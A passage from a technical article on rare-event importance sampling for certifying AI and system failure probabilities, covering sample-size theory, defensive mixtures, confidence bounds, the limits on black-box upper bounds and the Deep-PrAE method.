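A tester could instead apply the same checks to the weights of all 10,000 draws, including those where the system didn't fail. The results are then very poor, with an effective sample size of typically a few dozen and a k̂ of around 1. They correctly show that the proposal covers much of the real distribution badly, but the weights depend only on the real distribution and the proposal, not on where the system fails. The tester would get the same results if the upper fault were the only one, even though the estimate would then be accurate to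 within about 2%. A proposal that concentrates on rare inputs will nearly always do badly on this check, so a tester who insisted on passing it would have to give up most of the benefit of importance sampling, or at least reserve some draws for the real distribution in a defensive mixture.

### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general answer to how many draws a proposal needs. For a rare event, the number is roughly

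n ≈ exp( D(q*‖q) )

which is the exponential of the divergence that the cross-entropy method tries to minimise. If n is larger than this by a comfortable factor, the estimate is close to the truth with high probability. If n is smaller by a comfortable factor, the estimate probably falls short of the truth. The direction matters, because it means that too few draws lead to an underestimate in the typical run, not to an error that could go either way. How big the factor has to be depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies among real failures.

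In the two-fault example, the formula gives about 4 draws for the half-and-half mixture and 2.7 million for the proposal centred at 3. These figures indicate only the order of magnitude at which the estimate starts to make sense, and four draws are not enough for 10% accuracy. The figure of 2.7 million is still too low, because the proposal hits the lower fault on average only once in 30 million draws. The logarithm of the weight takes very different values at the two faults, so its average describes neither of them well.

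*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition instead. It uses the ratio of a failure's weight to p, where the failure is drawn at random from those that really occur. In a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the estimate divided by p converges to 1 if and only if this ratio becomes negligible compared with n. For the proposal centred at 3, 86% of real failures have a ratio above 12.6 million, so n has to be far larger than that, whereas for the mixture no failure has a ratio above 12.

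They also show that producing many failures is necessary for the estimate to converge, but not sufficient. If the expected number of failures in the sample doesn't grow without limit, the estimate can be zero with non-negligible probability. For some proposals, the expected number does grow without limit and the estimate still doesn't converge.

The tester can't use any of this as a stopping rule, because computing the divergence requires knowing q*. In practice, people estimate the variance from the data and stop when it is small enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this is unsound. For any tolerance ε, there is a number of draws, depending only on ε, at which the estimated variance falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same number works for every target distribution and proposal, however badly matched, as long as the quantity being estimated is suitably scaled. Some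 problems need arbitrarily more draws than that, so a tester who relies on the estimated variance is likely to stop long before the estimate is accurate.

The theorem is more conceptual than practical. With ε = 0.1, it only guarantees that the number of draws in question is below about 2 × 10³⁰³. It also concerns absolute variance, whereas a tester estimating a tiny probability cares about relative variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they have no proof for the self-normalised versions that people generally use. The theorem of Arief and colleagues covers a much narrower case, but it deals with relative error and realistic numbers of draws.

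Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight's expected share of the sum of all weights instead. They would accept a sample size once this share falls below a threshold such as 1%. In a test with 100 coin tosses, the proposal used a fair coin and the target used a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The share correctly showed that small samples were inadequate, while the estimated standard error was misleading and unstable. They also prove that convergence requires a small share.

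An importance sampling estimate can be badly wrong even when the sampled weights show no spread. Suppose the proposal picks one of N points uniformly, while the target puts slightly more than half of its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With a million points and 10,000 draws, there is a 99% chance that the sample misses the special point. Every sampled weight is then exactly 1/2, so no check on their spread can detect a problem, but the estimate of the total probability is half of what it should be. The tester could notice this error because a total probability has to be 1, but a failure probability has no known value to compare the estimate with.

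### When a missed fault does little harm

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a tester who can't list every dominating point may still be able to use importance sampling, because a missed fault can greatly increase the variance and still have almost no effect on the estimate. All four researchers also helped prove the underestimation theorem.

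The size of the error depends on where the missed fault starts. Keep the upper fault at 3 and the proposal centred there, and move the lower fault further out:

| Lower fault starts at | Share of failure probability missed | True relative variance of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | 86% | 6.5 × 10⁷ |
| −3 | 50% | 5.6 × 10⁸ |
| −3.6 | 11% | 9.8 × 10⁸ |
| −6 | 0.00007% | 6.0 × 10⁶ |
| −9 | practically none | 7.8 |

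The variance is a poor guide to how far the estimate falls below the true probability, and is largest in the row where the estimate is only 11% too low. The standard argument uses the variance because, by Chebyshev's inequality, a small variance guarantees that most runs are accurate, but a large variance doesn't imply that a typical run is inaccurate.

So Bai and colleagues define efficiency without it. An estimator is "strongly probabilistically efficient" if the tester can choose a number of draws that grows more slowly than any power of 1/p, and the relative error that holds with any fixed confidence then shrinks to zero. They prove this by splitting the failure set into a part that the proposal covers, with probability p₁, and a remainder with probability p₂. The remainder has to become a negligible share of p, the proposal has to be efficient for the covered part, and the chance that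 any of the n draws lands in the remainder has to go to zero. With probability at least 1 − α, the relative error is then at most

√( V₁ / ( n·(α − n·r) ) ) + p₂/p

where V₁ is the relative variance for the covered part and r is the chance that one draw lands in the remainder. With 10,000 draws and α = 5%, this gives 19% when the lower fault starts at −3.6 and 8% when it starts at −6. At −2.4 it gives 94%, which is no use to anyone.

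They derive from this that a proposal tilted towards the single most likely failure is strongly probabilistically efficient, under standard large-deviations assumptions with a finite number of dominating points. If several failures tie for most likely, the tester needs one component for each and can ignore the rest. The usual confidence intervals are also valid in the limit, provided the sample size n is large enough for the covered part but not so large that draws start landing in the remainder.

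Their experiments fit this. One reuses a sum of random variables from Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples. The variance goes to infinity, but with 10,000 draws the estimates are about as good as those from a method that covers both ends, because the neglected end contributes only 0.8% of the probability for a sum of 10 terms and almost nothing for 100. Another experiment adds Gaussian noise to an image of a handwritten digit and estimates how often a small neural network misreads it. They searched for dominating points for a week and stopped after finding 100, with many more probably left to find. Proposals that used 1 to 41 of these points gave nearly the same estimate, and they agreed with plain sampling at the noise levels where 10 million plain draws produced an estimate. Adding more points tended to widen the confidence interval.

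A third experiment used a ten-step random walk that fails if it ever reaches a certain level. The failures that lie behind the plane of the most likely point make up between 15% and 26% of the total, so a proposal that missed them would give a noticeably low estimate. The proposal did sample them, however. In the least rare setting, about 1.3% of its draws landed there, or some 130 out of 10,000, and their weights were moderate enough for the estimate to come out right. Bai and colleagues had to split the failure set differently to make their theorem explain this result. Leaving a dominating point out of the mixture therefore causes an underestimate only if the proposal also fails to sample the region around that point.

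Beh and colleagues have since found a simpler case where the estimate can be accurate even though the weights have infinite variance. There is one fault, at 5 or above, and the cross-entropy method fits both the centre and the spread of the bell curve. The exact optimum has a centre of 5.19 and a standard deviation of only 0.18, and its tail is so thin that the weights have infinite variance. But the divergence from q* is only 0.39, and 10,000 draws leave out less than 1% of the failure probability. They prove that the divergence stays bounded as the threshold rises, so the estimate converges as long as the number of draws keeps growing, at any rate. However, they conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once there are enough draws for both methods to work.

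The result of Bai and colleagues requires the proposal to include the most likely failure, which a tester with only black-box access can't be sure of finding. In the digit experiment, they found the dominating points in order of likelihood by solving an optimisation problem built from the network's weights, which such a tester can't see. A search based only on risk scores doesn't find failures in order of likelihood, and the cross-entropy run described earlier ended up at the less likely of two faults. Many minor faults could also add up. If a system has a thousand of them, each with 1% of the probability of the main one, together they are ten times as likely as the main one. The theorem covers a fixed number of points as the threshold rises, so it gives little assurance at the particular threshold the tester has to use.

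A weaker form of probabilistic efficiency requires only that the relative error stay below some fixed fraction less than 1. Bai and colleagues describe this as getting the magnitude right, which is often all that people want from a rare-event estimate. This standard is lenient for safety testing, because a method that covers a tenth of the failure probability and reports a figure ten times too low can satisfy it. Bai and colleagues also warn about the risk of underestimation. They present their criteria as a complement to the older ones, which they regard as safer wherever a tester can find all the dominating points.

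In every row of the table above, a run of 10,000 draws almost certainly produces about 5,000 failures, all at 3 or above, with an estimate near 0.00135 and a reported error of about 2%. The tester can't tell from these results whether the lower fault starts at −2.4 or at −9, and would need another source to find out.

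## What can be guaranteed about an unstructured black box

The 10,000 draws centred at 3 couldn't show whether a second fault existed, but they do show that the failure probability is unlikely to be far below 0.00135. Every importance sampling run gives a lower limit of this kind, however bad its proposal. Upper limits are much harder to get. If the tester knows nothing about where failures lie, no method can provide one with far fewer tests than plain testing needs.

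### Lower bounds

The lower limit comes from Markov's inequality. An importance sampling estimate is never negative and has mean p, so the probability that it is 20p or more is at most 5%. Otherwise, those cases alone would push the mean above p. So with probability at least 95%, 0.05 times the estimate is below p. For the estimate of 0.00135, this gives a lower limit of 0.00007.

*Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) proves a tighter lower bound for networks of linked random variables, and the same proof applies to a black box. The tester computes k independent estimates of the failure probability p and divides the smallest by a number α. The result exceeds p only if all k estimates exceed αp, which has probability at most 1/αᵏ. With five estimates, α ≈ 1.82 gives 95% confidence.

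If the tester splits the 10,000 draws into five batches of 2,000, the smallest estimate is typically about 0.0013 and the lower limit about 0.0007. Ten batches allow α = 1.35 and raise the lower limit to about 0.0009. Adding more batches eventually stops helping, because estimates from smaller batches vary more and the smallest one drops. Gogate and colleagues also give a version that uses the largest weights in a single sample instead of batches, and its lower limit here is about 0.00044.

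The limit holds even if the proposal is poor, because a proposal that can't reach some of the failures gives an estimate whose mean is below p. It also holds for splitting, which is unbiased too. Some estimators need the factor of 20, although it can look wasteful. In the splitting example with faults at 5 and −4, about 3% of runs estimated the failure probability at one in a thousand. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still above the true 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The limit is wrong in those runs, but a 95% limit may be wrong in up to 5% of runs.

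The lower limit is not guaranteed to be close to the true failure probability, and it is zero if none of the draws fails. It can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

### Why upper bounds are expensive

Suppose a tester wants to use n inputs to show that the failure probability is below some small number e. We divide the input space into 1/e pieces, each with probability e, and run the test on a system that never fails. The n inputs fall in at most n pieces, however the tester chooses them.

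Now suppose a second system fails everywhere in one randomly chosen piece and nowhere else, so its failure probability is e. The n inputs miss the faulty piece with probability at least 1 − ne. When they miss it, every test gives the same result as for the safe system, so the tester reports the same upper limit.

To be useful, the method should usually report a limit below e when the system is safe, say 95% of the time. On the faulty system it then reports a limit below e with probability at least 0.95 − ne. Every such report is wrong, and a method with 95% confidence may be wrong at most 5% of the time. Therefore

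0.95 − n·e ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 0.9/e

For e = 10⁻⁸ this is 90 million tests, compared with 300 million by the rule of three. The argument doesn't depend on how the tester picks the inputs, so it covers importance sampling, the cross-entropy method and splitting.

Most of the remaining gap disappears if the fault can have any shape. If the input space is divided into far smaller pieces and each fails independently with probability e, the failures are scattered everywhere and their total probability is about e. All n tests then miss with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ, and the same reasoning requires 0.95·(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ 2.94/e, compared with 3.00/e for the rule of three. A method that must be valid for every possible failure set can therefore use at most about 2% fewer tests than plain sampling.

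Finding some failures doesn't make it easier to rule out others. If the known failures have total probability p₀, a hidden failure with probability e can raise the total to p₀ + e, and ruling that out still takes about 0.9/e tests.

Computer scientists study the same limit in approximate counting, where an algorithm estimates the size of a hidden set S among N items and can learn about S only by checking whether particular items belong to it. Aaronson, Kothari and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum Lower Bounds for Approximate Counting via Laurent Polynomials*, treat it as easy to see that a non-quantum randomised algorithm needs on the order of N/|S| checks to estimate |S| within a factor of two. An appendix to *Basic quantum subroutines* (2023) proves that estimating |S| within a relative error of ε, with probability 5/6, takes at least on the order of N/(ε²|S|) checks, unless the algorithm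 checks nearly every item. Since |S|/N corresponds to p, this bound is 1/(ε²p), which is what plain sampling needs up to a constant factor.

A collection of real failures, for example from incident reports, doesn't remove the limit either. Aaronson and colleagues sketch a proof that random members of S help only if there are about √|S| of them. With that many, some members start to appear twice, and the tester can estimate the size of S from the number of repeats. If there are 10²⁰ equally likely inputs and one in 10⁸ fails, S has 10¹² members, and the tester needs more than a million random failures to expect one repeat, while with continuous inputs repeats never happen.

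The limit depends on the input space being finely divisible. A system with 1,000 equally likely inputs can't have a fault of probability 10⁻⁸, and testing each input once gives the exact failure probability. There are far too many possible prompts and traffic scenes to test each one. The limit also assumes that testing one input gives no information about any other. If the tester knows, for example, that a failing input keeps failing when it becomes more extreme, one test can rule out many inputs at once and the limit no longer applies.

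### Mixing in real draws

A tester who accepts this limit can still protect an importance sampling estimate against large faults that the proposal misses. The usual way is a defensive mixture, which takes a fixed share a of the draws from the real distribution f and the rest from the proposal q:

q_a(x) = a·f(x) + (1 − a)·q(x)

The weight f/q_a is then at most 1/a. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) credits the idea to Hesterberg and the related "safe" mixtures to Owen and Zhou (*Safe and effective importance sampling*, 2000).

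Because no weight exceeds 1/a, the average squared score is at most p/a. With a = 0.1, the method therefore needs at most about ten times as many draws as plain sampling, even if the proposal is useless. If the proposal is good, the mixture multiplies its average squared score by at most 1/(1 − a), an increase of about 11%. The guarantee alone does not justify importance sampling, because, as *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) notes, the guaranteed bound on the variance is smallest at a = 1, which is plain sampling.

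In the earlier example, the faults are at 3 and −2.4 and the proposal is centred at 3. With a = 0.1 and 10,000 draws, about 1,000 draws come from the real distribution, and about eight of those land in the lower fault. The chance that none do is less than 1 in 3,000. Each of the eight has a weight of almost exactly 10, so together they add the missing 0.008 or so to the estimate. The relative error is now about 30%, worse than the 10% of plain sampling. But the effective sample size drops from 2,280 to about 11, so the tester can see that something is wrong and add a second component at −2.4.

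If the missed region has a probability of one in a million, the same 1,000 real draws hit it in about one run out of 1,000. In the other 999 runs, the results look as reassuring as they did without the mixture. When no draw lands in a region, the 95% upper limit on that region's probability is 3/(an), because each draw has at least a times the region's real probability of landing there. For a = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this limit is 0.003, ten times higher than the 0.0003 that 10,000 plain draws would give.

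Taking a very small share of draws from the real distribution bounds the weights but does little to detect failures. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) describes a rare-event test with 108 components aimed at suspected failures and the real distribution as the 109th. An optimiser chose the shares, subject to a minimum of 0.1/109 for each. If the real distribution gets only that minimum, the weights can't exceed 1,090, but only about nine of 10,000 draws would come from it.

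When the tester learns the proposal from data, they also have to allow for learning errors when choosing the share a. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives a variance bound with two terms. One is a measure of the learned density's error divided by a, which gets large when a is too small. The other is a/(1 − a), which gets large when a is too close to 1. To find the best share, the tester would have to know how large the learned density's error is.

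Constrained Gaussian mixtures use a different safeguard, which is to keep every component of the proposal wide enough for its tails to cover the real distribution. In the two-fault example, doubling the variance of the bell curve centred at 3 limits the weights to 127. But a sample of 10,000 draws from the wider curve still hits the fault at −2.4 only about half the time, so this protects less well than taking 10% of draws from the real distribution.

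With language models, the limit on the weights depends on whether the tester mixes the two models at every token (a word or word fragment) or once per response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a deliberately unsafe version of a model as the proposal and mix the original model back in at every token. Each token then has a weight of at most 1/a, but the weight of a response is the product of its token weights. With a = 0.5 and 100 tokens, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Angell and colleagues say that the mixing reduces the variance of the estimate and keeps the divergence between the original model and the proposal finite, but neither property puts a useful limit on the weights. To keep the limit at 1/a, the tester would have to choose between the two models once per response.

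### Confidence limits for weighted draws

A confidence limit must account for draws that the run could have produced but didn't, so every standard inequality requires some information that can't be obtained from the observed draws.

Chebyshev's inequality guarantees a relative error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, after V/(δε²) draws, but using it requires knowing V, the true relative variance of one draw. In the two-fault example without real draws, V is 6.5 × 10⁷, so ε = 10% and δ = 5% require 130 billion draws. The V estimated from the sample is typically 3.4, and a tester who used that estimate would conclude that 6,800 draws were enough.

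The median-of-means method splits the draws into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. It also needs a finite variance, and a confidence limit requires a known bound on that variance. The number of draws it needs grows with log(1/δ), rather than with 1/δ as for Chebyshev. For rare failures, though, the median discards the groups that contain a rare draw with a huge weight. If the 3,000 testers in the earlier example combined their results by taking the median, they would report 0.00135.

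Hoeffding's inequality needs only an upper limit on the scores, which a defensive mixture provides. Bernstein's inequality needs that limit and the variance, and is much tighter when the variance is small. An "empirical" form replaces the true variance with the sample variance and adds a correction. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, apply it to weighted failures from a defensive mixture. With probability at least 1 − δ,

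p ≤ estimate + √( 2·v·ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7·ln(2/δ) / ( 3·a·(n − 1) )

where v is the sample variance of the scores. The last term allows for faults that the sample missed, and it doesn't shrink however good the proposal is.

These are the 95% upper limits that each method gives after 10,000 draws without a single failure. Every row except the first uses a defensive mixture with a = 0.1:

| Method | What the tester must know | Upper limit on p |
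|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, counting failures | All draws are real | 0.0003 |
| Mixture, counting failures | The share of real draws | 0.003 |
| Empirical Bernstein | The largest possible weight | 0.009 |
| Chebyshev | A bound on the variance | 0.02 |
| Median of means | A bound on the variance | 0.1 |
| Hoeffding | The largest possible weight | 0.12 |

(For Chebyshev and the median of means, the bound on the variance is p/a, which follows from the limit on the weights.)

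Plain sampling can give a tighter upper limit on p even when the proposal is excellent. Suppose the system fails only at 3 and above, so that p is 0.00135, and the proposal is centred at 3. The mixture estimates p to within about 2%, but the empirical Bernstein upper limit is 0.010, almost entirely because of the bound's last term. Ten thousand plain draws would include 13 or 14 failures and give an upper limit of about 0.002.

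Dietrich's team report a case where the weighted limit was better. They estimated how often a simulated quadrotor drone leaves its permitted range of heights. With a million draws, 85% of them real, and 99.9999% confidence, the weighted upper limit was 0.0138 and the standard binomial limit was 0.0143. A plain run of 100 million draws gave an estimate of about 0.0137 for the true probability. But failures were common in this test, at more than one in a hundred. The standard limit is better once failures are rare enough, because with the same settings the last term of the weighted limit alone is 4 × 10⁻⁵, while a million plain draws without a failure would give a standard limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

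Ordinary confidence intervals avoid these wide limits by relying on the sample variance. In a heavy-tailed test in *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026), they contained the true value far less often than stated, as did intervals from Pareto-smoothed importance sampling. The paper's proposed Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage, but they have no guarantee. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) gives guarantees, even for weights with infinite variance. But these depend on a divergence between the target distribution and the proposal, and that divergence is again unknown when the target is q*.

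### When the tester adapts along the way

The empirical Bernstein limit assumes that the tester fixes the proposal and the number of draws in advance. In practice, testers change the proposal when they find failures and stop when the results look clear. Recent work handles this with confidence sequences, which are limits that hold simultaneously at every point of the test.

The tighter confidence bounds work like a betting game. For each candidate value m of the failure probability, a gambler starts with one unit of money and uses all past results to bet on whether the next weighted score will be above or below m. If m is the true value, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can therefore check after each draw and reject every m for which the gambler has reached 20 units. The proposal may also change between draws,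 because the mean of the next weighted score is still the true failure probability, whatever happened before.

This flexibility doesn't remove the limit on upper bounds. With a defensive mixture and no failures so far, the largest possible bet against m multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − am) at each draw. The multiple reaches 20 after n draws when m is about 3/(an), which is the same figure that simple counting gives. A gambler who always bets this much loses everything at the first failure with the maximum weight, so practical schemes bet less and give slightly wider limits.

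*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses such bets to compute an upper limit on the expected cost of a new control policy from runs of the current one, and clips any weight above a fixed maximum. The limit is valid under any stopping rule. Clipping alone can only lower an estimate, so an upper limit based on clipped weights must also account for what the clipping removed.

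*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) allows the proposal to change as well, and tests whether a simplified neural network behaves like the original when an experimenter alters their internal states. One simplified image classifier agreed with the original about 99% of the time. With plain draws, betting needed 64 tests to certify at least 90% agreement, while a Hoeffding limit needed 1,141. When 30% of the draws came from a proposal aimed at the most influential neurons, betting needed 131 tests. Disagreements were not especially rare, so this result is weak evidence about probabilities like one in a million. But the slower certification is consistent with the theory, and Asiaee concludes that adaptive proposals are more useful for finding failures than for certifying that a system rarely fails.

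## Upper bounds when failures follow a monotone pattern

If nothing is known about where failures lie, a safe result on one input gives no information about any other, so showing that the failure probability is below e takes about 3/e runs without a failure. In many physical systems, a safe result on one input suggests that milder inputs are safe too. For example, a car that stops in time when the vehicle ahead brakes hard should also stop in time when that vehicle brakes gently. Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, or Deep-PrAE, uses this kind of knowledge to get an upper bound from a modest number of tests. Arief and colleagues presented it in 2021 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, and later published a longer version in the journal *Operations Research*.

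### How one safe test rules out many failures

Suppose every coordinate of the input is zero or positive, and larger values are more extreme. The mixture theorem assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which here means that if an input x is in the failure set S, so is any input x′ that is at least as large in every coordinate.

Because failures are monotone, if a test on x′ is safe, every input whose coordinates are all at or below those of x′ is safe too. Each safe test shows that a whole box of inputs is safe, with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at the tested input. The union of these boxes is called the orthogonally monotone hull. Every failure lies outside the hull, so the failure probability p is at most the probability that a random input falls outside it.

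Take two independent inputs, each exponentially distributed with mean 1, so that each exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ. The tester runs two tests, at (12, 9) and (9, 12), and both are safe. An input outside the hull must have its first coordinate above 12, its second above 12, or both above 9. The probability of this is

2e⁻¹² + e⁻¹⁸ − 2e⁻²¹ ≈ 1.23 × 10⁻⁵

Plain sampling would need about 244,000 runs without a failure to give the same upper limit, and that limit would hold only with 95% confidence. The limit from the two tests is certain if S is monotone. Without that assumption, the tests show only that two particular inputs are safe.

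More tests can tighten the bound. Suppose the system fails when the two inputs add up to 22 or more, which has probability 6.4 × 10⁻⁹. The tester fixes the first input at each whole number from 1 to 21 and searches for the value of the second input at which failures begin. Halving the search interval ten times locates each value to within about 0.02. These 210 tests give an upper bound of at most 1.11 × 10⁻⁸, less than twice the true probability. Plain sampling would need about 270 million runs without a failure to give the same bound.

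The failing tests also give a lower bound on p. By monotonicity, every input beyond a failing input in all coordinates also fails, so p is at least the probability of that region. In the example, the failing tests among the 210 give a lower bound of at least 3.7 × 10⁻⁹.

This works much less well with many inputs. The same search with 15 inputs would have to cover more than 10¹⁸ lines. Random tests don't help much either, because a safe result rules out failure at the centre of a box only if the test lies beyond the centre in every coordinate. The probability that a uniformly random test does so is 1 in 4 with two inputs and 1 in 32,768 with 15. Even if 10,000 such tests with 15 inputs are all safe, the hull has only a 26% chance of including the centre.

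### Settling for an upper bound

With two inputs, the tester can work out the probability outside the hull by hand. With more inputs and thousands of safe tests, this usually takes another round of sampling, which has an error of its own. Arief and colleagues therefore define a weaker form of their efficiency certificate. An estimator has the relaxed efficiency certificate for an upper bound if

P( estimate < (1 − ε)·p ) ≤ δ

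with a number of draws that grows at most polynomially in log(1/p). The estimate may be far too high, but it is unlikely to be materially too low.

An estimator that is biased upwards can satisfy this certificate fairly easily. Suppose the estimate is the average of n independent scores whose mean p̄ is at least p, and let V̄ be the variance of one score divided by p̄². An estimate below (1 − ε)p is also below (1 − ε)p̄, so it falls more than εp̄ below its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens with probability at most δ when n = V̄/(δε²). If V̄ grows at most polynomially in log(1/p̄), then n grows at most polynomially in log(1/p), because log(1/p̄) ≤ log(1/p).

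Deep-PrAE needs to control the variance of its estimate of p̄, the probability of a set that the tester has built and can examine. Ordinary importance sampling on a black box requires controlling the variance over the real failure set, which the tester can't see.

The usefulness of a certified bound depends on how close p̄ is to p, which the certificate does not guarantee. For example, an estimator that always returns a failure probability of 1 qualifies for the certificate, because it has no variance and its mean is at least p.

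### The algorithm

Deep-PrAE first learns a set that contains every failure and then estimates the probability of that set:

1. Choose n₁ inputs, run the system on each and record whether it fails. The inputs can come from any method, including the cross-entropy method and splitting.
2. Train a neural network ĝ on these results to predict failure, with an output between 0 and 1. Inputs that score κ or more form the learned failure set, and κ starts at, say, 0.5.
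3. Change κ to the largest value at which every input that the network classes as safe lies inside the hull.
4. Find all the dominating points of the learned set.
5. Draw n₂ inputs from a mixture with one tilted component per dominating point, all with equal shares. Add up the weights of the draws that land in the learned set and divide by n₂.

The guarantee comes from step 3. A network trained on a finite number of tests will normally class some failures as safe. After step 3, everything it classes as safe lies inside the hull, where there are no failures, so the learned set contains every failure however poor the network is. A suitable κ always exists, because at a low enough value the network classes nothing as safe and p̄ is 1. The threshold can also go up. In one illustration it rose from 0.5 to 0.74, because at 0.5 the network classed more inputs as failures than the guarantee required.

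To check a particular κ, the tester looks at the inputs that the network classes as safe and finds the one that sticks out furthest from the hull. If X₁, X₂, … are the safe tests and j runs over the coordinates, the distance is

max over x with ĝ(x) ≤ κ of minᵢ maxⱼ ( xⱼ − Xᵢⱼ )

If this is positive, the network still classifies some input outside the hull as safe, so κ must be lower. The tester can find the right value by bisection.

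In step 4, the tester finds the most likely point in the learned set, which is where the rate function I(x) is smallest. The tester then removes everything on or beyond the plane through that point, finds the most likely point in what remains, and repeats until nothing is left. By the mixture theorem, a proposal with a component at each of these points has a controlled variance.

Both steps require an exact search over a neural network, and Arief and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit computes y = max(u, 0). With an on/off variable z and a number M larger than u can ever be in size, this is equivalent to four linear inequalities:

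y ≥ u, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u + M(1 − z), y ≤ M·z

Setting z to 1 makes y equal u, and setting it to 0 makes y zero. The network becomes a set of linear constraints with one on/off variable per ReLU unit. For Gaussian inputs, I(x) is quadratic, and specialised solvers exist for such problems. A faster approximate search could miss a dominating point and bring back the hidden underestimate the method is meant to prevent.

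The network in these programs is the tester's own classifier. The AI system being tested can be any size because the tester doesn't need access to its internals.

### The second stage does not run the system

In step 5, the tester checks whether each draw is in the learned set by evaluating the small network. The tester runs the actual system only for the n₁ first-stage tests, so the second stage can use a very large number of draws with little compute.

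For moderately small probabilities, this makes much of the algorithm unnecessary. In the example with two safe tests, p̄ is 1.23 × 10⁻⁵, and plain sampling needs about eight million draws to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. That many simulated drives would take a lot of computation, but each draw here only needs to be compared with two known points. Searching for dominating points is worthwhile when p̄ is too small to estimate even with billions of these draws, as in one of Arief and colleagues' experiments, where the failure probability is around 10⁻²⁴.

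When the tester does use the mixture, every draw in the learned set has a weight of at most J·e^(−I(a*)), by the mixture theorem. This bound can be far below 1, the lowest bound a defensive mixture can give.

The region outside the hull of the two safe tests has three dominating points, at (12, 1), (1, 12) and (9, 9). In the first two, one input stays at its mean of 1 because only the other has to be extreme. With three equal components, no weight exceeds 6.0 × 10⁻⁴. The relative variance of one draw is then below 49, so a relative error of 10% requires at most about 4,800 draws. Because the weights are bounded, the tester can also use Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality to get a confidence limit for p̄ that holds for the actual number of draws.

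Arief and colleagues also try a variant that runs the real system on the second-stage draws and counts only real failures, so it estimates p instead of p̄. They warn that this variant has no efficiency certificate and could therefore underestimate p. If the failure set is monotone, however, the limit on the weights restricts how much the draws can miss. If the system never fails in 10,000 draws from the three-component mixture, the 95% upper limit on p is 3 × 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ / 10,000, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. That is almost 70 times lower than the bound from the two safe tests alone, and more than 1,600 times lower than the 3 × 10⁻⁴ that 10,000 plain draws would give.

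### The lazy learner

A simpler method, which Arief and colleagues call the lazy learner, skips the neural network and applies the mixture directly to the region outside the hull. The boundary of this region is an irregular staircase, and many of its corners count as dominating points even though they don't correspond to any separate fault. In a two-dimensional illustration, the real failure set has two dominating points. Deep-PrAE also finds two, but the lazy learner finds 64. The bound on the relative variance grows in proportion to the number of components, so the extra components can make the estimate noisier. They also make the search longer.

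But for the same first-stage tests, Deep-PrAE's smoother boundary can't give a lower p̄ than the lazy learner's. The region outside the hull is the smallest that is sure to contain every failure, and the learned set contains all of that region and usually more. Arief and colleagues nevertheless report that the lazy learner gave looser upper bounds in an experiment, by up to two orders of magnitude, and attribute this to its redundant dominating points. Redundant components can add noise, but they can't raise the mean of the estimate, so the gap must come from sampling error, different first-stage tests or an inexact implementation.

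A tester could also combine the two methods by drawing from Deep-PrAE's mixture but counting only draws that land outside the hull. This estimate has the lazy learner's lower mean and needs fewer components. The limit on the weights still holds, because the region outside the hull is part of the learned set.

### The matching lower bound

The lower-bound version of Deep-PrAE uses the region beyond the failing tests, which lies inside the true failure set. The tester trains the same kind of network and picks the smallest κ at which everything the network classifies as failing lies inside this region. The second stage then estimates the probability of the learned set as before.

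The learned set now contains no safe inputs, so its probability is at most p. The corresponding certificate requires that the estimate be unlikely to exceed (1 + ε)p. The upper and lower bounds together give an interval for p. Arief and colleagues consider the upper bound more important for judging risk and use the lower bound mainly to measure how loose the upper one is.

This lower bound can be tighter than the one from Markov's inequality, but a system that isn't monotone can make it wrong.

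### A guarantee for any classifier

Theorem 3 is the central result in both versions of the paper. If the failure set is orthogonally monotone and the learned set meets the conditions of the mixture theorem, then Deep-PrAE has the relaxed efficiency certificate for an upper bound, and the number of first-stage tests can stay constant as failures get rarer. In the proof, the first-stage results are held fixed. The learned set then contains the failure set, so p̄ is at least p. The mixture theorem controls V̄, and the argument from Chebyshev's inequality completes the proof.

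The theorem holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, and regardless of how the tester chose the first-stage inputs. They could come from a cross-entropy run that missed half of the failures. The hull won't extend far in directions the run didn't explore, so the learned set will include those directions and the bound will be loose.

The learned set may not always meet the conditions. In the journal version, the mixture theorem assumes a monotone set, and an ordinary ReLU network can learn a set that isn't monotone even when the real failure set is. The conference version covers only Gaussian inputs but has a milder condition. Near its most likely point, the learned set must contain a wedge-shaped piece whose size doesn't shrink as failures get rarer. Arief and colleagues show that this holds for sets defined by a piecewise linear function, which is what a ReLU network computes. But the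 tester trains a new network at each level of rarity, so it is still an assumption that the wedge's size stays fixed. If the conditions fail, p̄ is still at least p, but the second stage may need more draws than the theorem allows.

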